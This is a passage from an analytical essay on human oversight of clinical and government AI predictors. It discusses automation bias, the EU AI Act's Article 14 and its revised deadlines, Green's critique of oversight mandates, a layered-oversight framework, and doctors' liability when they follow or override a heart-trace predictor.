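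Automation bias would be hard to prove in court. A single decision rarely shows it, and proving it requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might look for signs of inattention in the time stamps of decisions. Time stamps could easily mislead when humans cannot perceive the cue. A cardiologist who accepted a score after five seconds may have wrongly skipped the chart, but looking at the trace for five more minutes would probably have changed nothing.

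The Act does not mention the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may therefore design systems that encourage people to overcorrect. This is a particular danger when people cannot perceive the cue, because a cardiologist told to be sceptical will most doubt high scores on normal-looking traces, where the predictor could help most.

### When the European rules apply

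The European Union's rules for high-risk AI are not yet in force. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The law firm Taylor Wessing gives the earlier dates.

| Type of high-risk system | Earlier date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses, such as criminal proceedings | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
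| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Systems already in use before these dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. Whether Article 14 applies to a private hospital's existing predictor could therefore depend on whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

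The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14, but they weakened a related duty. Organisations no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, only to take measures to support that understanding. The Commission can also limit particular requirements for products whose own laws already give equivalent protection. Medical devices remain under the high-risk rules for now. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a plan to simplify medical device law, would also change the AI Act's list of product laws, so a hospital should check before 2028 whether the high-risk rules still apply.

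### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Rules like these may do harm if people cannot do what the rules require. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world, 23 of them passed or proposed laws. According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that their overrides usually make decisions worse. Green concludes that requiring a person to check an algorithm makes a bad algorithm look safe, and shifts the blame for its errors from the people who chose it to the people who operate it.

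Green's example from Detroit shows how blame shifts from a system to the people who use it. Police arrested a Black man because of a false match by a facial recognition system. The companies that had supplied the technology blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time but said that the investigation had failed, not the technology.

A court can also end up asking for the impossible. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the COMPAS risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But as Green points out, a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

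EU data protection law restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing, and European and British regulators have advised that a decision may count as automated if the person almost always agrees with the machine. When the machine uses a cue that people cannot perceive, this advice could force them to make bad overrides. Suppose a cardiologist has a good reason to depart from the predictor for 3 patients in 100 and is right to agree with it on the other 97. If the hospital expected ten overrides as proof that the cardiologist was really deciding, seven would have no good reason.

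Green also argues that checking a prediction is harder than making one, since governments usually adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff. This argument is even stronger when the overseer cannot perceive the evidence. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) similarly complains that regulators expect busy clinicians to catch the errors of complex systems while caring for patients, which makes the clinicians the final guarantors of the systems' safety.

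But the first step of Green's argument is too broad to apply to a doctor who knows the patient. Green doubts that people can correct for facts an algorithm leaves out, because they tend to give too much weight to whatever it emphasises. Yet players in the hiring game described earlier used such a fact well once they knew exactly what it meant, and the better bail judges outperformed the algorithm by using information it lacked. These examples support oversight with a narrow purpose, but they offer little support for asking a person to approve every score.

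### Specifying oversight so that it can be tested

One reply to Green is that oversight often fails because nobody has defined the overseer's job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to define it. An overseer can detect a problem only if signs of it are available and the overseer can notice and correctly interpret them. The overseer then needs the authority and skill to act, and an action that would help.

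For a heart-trace predictor, an error from a misplaced electrode can meet all of these conditions. A wrong score on a sound, normal-looking trace fails the first condition if the chart and the examination show no sign of the error either. A hospital that checked the likely errors against these conditions before using the predictor would learn which ones its cardiologists could not catch.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. Someone at the bedside can correct individual outputs as they arrive, while someone else studies results from many patients and can have the system retrained or withdrawn. A third person checks that the hospital meets its legal duties. This division helps when humans cannot perceive the cues, because errors that nobody can see in one patient may show up in the outcomes of several hundred. Article 14 refers to the "natural persons" to whom oversight is assigned,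 which seems to allow this division, provided that someone can still override the system in a particular case.

The framework has been tested only lightly. Gaube and colleagues filled in its template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example usefully revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. But none of this shows that using the template reduces harm, which is how the framework defines effective oversight. Gaube and colleagues also accept that human oversight may sometimes be impossible.

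Green would also keep human oversight. Under Green's proposal, a government agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable and that people can oversee it, then get public approval before using it. The evidence would come from experiments, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring the algorithm in use. For a hidden-cue predictor, the first stage would miss the most important factor, the overseer's private information, because members of the public have no patients. Otherwise, Green's proposal is much like that of Gaube and colleagues. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but its text does not specify an experiment that would prove it.

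### Liability for following and for overriding

A doctor can harm a patient by following a wrong prediction or by rejecting a right one. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. To override it, the doctor has to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and may be liable for the delay in treatment if the tool was right.

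A cardiologist who cancels a flag because the trace looks normal has a weaker defence than the endocrinologist, who can at least see the nodule and explain why it looks like a cyst. Malpractice cases generally depend on whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have, and for decades a competent cardiologist would have relied on a normal reading. But if the hospital has records of many flagged patients with normal-looking traces who turned out to be ill, a patient's lawyer could use them to argue that the normal reading was no reason to cancel the flag.

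A cardiologist who accepts a wrong score is easier to defend if nothing in the trace, the chart or the examination contradicted it, because it is hard to say what a more careful doctor would have done differently. The patient would then more naturally complain against the company that supplied the predictor or the hospital that approved it. But if the trace showed an obvious heart attack, the score would be a poor excuse for missing it.

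The risk of being sued could discourage even good overrides. In the earlier monitoring example, a normal recent ultrasound was a good reason to cancel a flag, although 3% of those patients had a weak heart. Cancelling the flags of 1,000 such patients would spare 970 a needless test and miss 30 weak hearts. Each of the 30 would have a written warning on file that a doctor had dismissed, while few of the 970 would sue if they were given an extra ultrasound. A doctor who thought only about lawsuits would never cancel a flag and would also order extra tests for patients the predictor had cleared.

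An agreed list of facts that justify an override can reduce this pressure, especially if the hospital publishes the evidence for each. A doctor who cancels a flag because of a listed fact is following hospital policy, and the hospital shares responsibility for the result. The list may not protect the doctor in court, but it gives the court a better standard than hindsight for judging the decision. The hospital should be wary of banning all other overrides, since Article 14 will require overseers of high-risk systems to be able to disregard an output in any particular situation.
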